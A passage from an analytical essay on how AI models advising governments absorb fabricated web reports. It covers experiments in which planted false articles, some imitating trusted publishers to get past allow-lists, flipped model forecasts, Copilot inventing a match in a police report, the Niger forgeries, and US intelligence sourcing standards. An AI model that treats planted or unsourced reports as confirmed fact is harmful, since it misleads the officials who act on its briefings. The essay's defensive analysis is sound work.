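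| Will Nice win the French football league in 2025–26? | 1% | 25% | 85% |

In each case the model's reasoning described the false articles as "recent confirmed developments". The change in the Tether forecast multiplied the odds by about 108. Five independent reports could justify that if each multiplied the odds by about 2.5. If all five came from one source, they should count as one report, which would raise the forecast from 15 to 31 per cent.

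Accepting articles only from approved publishers worked well unless the false articles carried an approved publisher's name. The system reversed its forecast on 14 per cent of questions when the false articles came from obscure publishers, but on 77 per cent when they imitated trusted ones, about the same as with no defence. A system that uses an approved list therefore also needs to confirm that the publisher issued each article, for example by fetching it from the publisher's own site.

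Genuine news also misled the forecaster, which was badly wrong, for example, after reports of an apology letter from Zelensky to Trump. The researchers conclude that the model treats any evidence on the subject as strong. A forecast is also easier to influence than a minister, and neither study measured what a human would have done after reading the result.

### Inventions in official documents

An invented event has already entered an official assessment through a chatbot, although the chatbot itself seems to have made it up. West Midlands Police, in England, wrote an intelligence report on supporters of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv before local authorities barred them from a match at Aston Villa in November 2025. The report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first blamed a Google search, then told a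 parliamentary committee in January 2026 that the error came from Microsoft's Copilot.

Made-up citations are a related problem. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee to the Australian government for a report that cited nonexistent academic works and misquoted a court judgment. The firm had used an OpenAI model to help prepare the report.

A reader can expose a made-up citation by looking for the source and failing to find it. That check would not expose the false report about the border guards, which began on the web, because the six pages exist and do say that four guards died. The reader would have to find out where the pages got the story.

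To prove that a fabrication from the web had reached an official document through a model, investigators would need the document, the pages the model retrieved, and evidence that the model's answer drew on those pages. Guildford's two explanations show how difficult this can be when an organisation doesn't keep such records.

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI in intelligence work that uses public information, describes verification as the stage that matters most for reliability and has been studied least. Only one paper in the review directly measured how often an AI system made things up. None proposed a complete verification method that combined comparing sources, tracing their origins and detecting deliberate deception.

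### The Niger documents

Officials made the same kind of mistake before language models existed. In late 2001 and early 2002, Italian military intelligence told Washington that Niger had agreed to sell uranium to Iraq. The reports drew on forged documents. As in Jeffrey Lewis's novel, real facts surrounded the invented agreement. Niger mines uranium, Iraq had bought some from it in the early 1980s, and an Iraqi envoy had visited in 1999.

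An Italian journalist gave copies of the documents to the American embassy in Rome in October 2002. A State Department analyst soon suspected they were forged. President George W. Bush nevertheless told Congress in January 2003 that the British government had learned that Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa.

The International Atomic Energy Agency received the documents the following month and quickly found they were not authentic. One letter, dated October 2000, had the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. The agency reported its finding to the UN Security Council on 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion of Iraq began.

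In November 2002 a French official told the Americans that France also had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, which seemed to be separate confirmation. According to the US Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report, Washington learned in March 2003 that France had based its initial assessment on the same forged documents.

The British case is less clear. The Butler Review, an official inquiry, concluded in 2004 that Britain's claim was well founded and rested on other intelligence, and that Britain did not have the forged documents when it made its assessment. So the forgery does not explain everything governments said about uranium from Africa.

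Part of the problem was that each agency protected its sources, so a service that received a report from an ally often could not see the documents behind it. Even when nothing is secret, a model that summarises web pages can create the same problem by leaving out where the pages got their story.

### What the intelligence standards ask for

After intelligence failures before the September 11 attacks and the Iraq war, Congress required common standards for American intelligence analysis. The Director of National Intelligence issued them as Intelligence Community Directives, or ICDs. ICD 206 covers sources and ICD 203 the quality of analysis. Both date from 2007, but the rules below come from the 2015 versions.

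ICD 206 requires analysts to cite the sources their judgements depend on. They must also describe what affects a source's credibility, such as whether it had direct access to the information, what its motives were, and whether someone might be using it to deceive. A summary should explain the overall strengths and weaknesses of the evidence.

ICD 203 assigns standard ranges to probability words. For example, "unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent and "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent. In the border example, the model that assumed the attack had happened would rate hostile intent "likely", although the correct calculation makes it "unlikely".

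The directive also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgement, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind it. It bars analysts from putting both in one sentence, because readers might confuse them. An analyst might write that the attack is unlikely to have happened, then add in a separate sentence that confidence in this judgement is low because nobody has reached the crossing.

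| Requirement | Directive | Can a briefing written by a model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cite the sources behind each judgement | 206 | Yes for retrieved pages, if the system keeps the links; not for claims that come from the model's weights |
| Describe each source's access, motives and possible deception | 206 | In part; the pages may not identify the original source at all |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgements | 203 | Yes in form, but an invented attack would probably appear as information |
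| Use the standard terms for likelihood | 203 | Yes, though the underlying estimate may be wrong |
| Keep likelihood and confidence apart | 203 | Yes in form; judging the evidence still requires knowing which reports share an origin |
| Consider alternative explanations | 203 | Yes, especially if the instructions include the possibility that the event never happened |
| Make accurate judgements | 203 | Only later events or better evidence can show this |

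A model can easily follow the rules about wording and layout, and the resulting briefing can mislead policymakers because footnotes and careful probability terms make it look as though somebody has checked its claims. A model that is well calibrated on average can still mislead them, since its errors may all concern one invented crisis.

Meeting the sourcing rules requires changing the system as well as the prompt. The system could store every page it retrieved, label each claim about an event with its earliest known origin, and keep that label in the recommendation. Claims without a retrieved source would need a different label, since a link the model adds afterwards may not be where the claim came from. The origin would still often be unknown, in which case the system could mark it as unknown in the briefing.

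The directives are also limited to analysis that the intelligence agencies formally distribute. They don't automatically apply when a Pentagon employee asks GenAI.mil about a border dispute or when a diplomat uses StateChat to prepare for a meeting.

### Wider reading and shared errors

A model may still do better than the official it assists. It can search in many languages and read dozens of pages in the time a busy person takes to read two. It is also well suited to the kind of check that exposed the Niger documents, which compared a letter's date with a list of foreign ministers. That is tedious for a person but simple for a model, and the answer is on plenty of reliable pages. Chatbots also did better than search engines in NPR's test of foreign propaganda.

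Some evidence suggests that models can reason usefully during a real crisis. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested models on the early stages of that year's conflict in the Middle East, giving them only the information available at each point. The models often reasoned well about military position, deterrence and material limits. They were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politically ambiguous situations with many participants. A disputed report of a border killing would be an ambiguous situation of this kind.

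Searching in more languages adds less information than it seems to if the pages all repeat one story. It can also add slanted material, since models' answers tend to favour those in power when the question is in the language of a country with little press freedom. Searching in more languages probably helps most when a false report contradicts well-documented facts, and least in a data void, where little reliable information exists.

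Pozniak and Sania argue that ministries and allied governments could fail in the same way at the same time if they rely on models from the same vendors. They don't measure this risk, and secrecy makes it hard to find out how many governments depend on the same systems.

Suppose three offices each have a 10 per cent chance of accepting a particular invented event as fact. If their errors are independent, all three will accept it 0.1 per cent of the time. At least one will accept it 27.1 per cent of the time, and in nearly all of those cases another office will disagree, which gives someone a reason to investigate. If the three offices use the same model with the same search results and always get the same answer, all three will accept the event 10 per cent of the time and they will never disagree. The average number of mistaken offices is the same in both cases, so auditing each office separately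 would not reveal the difference.

Real systems would fall somewhere between these extremes. The CSIS nuclear benchmark found that the same model often gives different recommendations when asked the same question again. But two offices can disagree about whether to send surveillance equipment while both assume that four guards died. Their disagreement might make the deaths seem more certain, since neither side questions them.

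The Pentagon's decision to offer chatbots from three companies should reduce the risk from any one model's peculiarities, but it protects less against a false page that all three can find. The forecasting systems in *One Fabrication Is Enough* usually found the false article when they ran their own searches, and in other experiments models from different companies have accepted the same reworded reports. Agreement between two chatbots is therefore weak confirmation unless their sources have different origins. Embassy staff, satellite images or a call to the border district would be a more independent check.

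Offices cannot check every claim this way, so they need to know which ones affect the recommendation. Staff can ask the model for a recommendation with the alleged attack in the briefing, then again without it. If the model recommends sending equipment only when the attack is included, staff know to verify the attack before the minister acts. They would have to run each version several times, because the recommendation might also change by chance.
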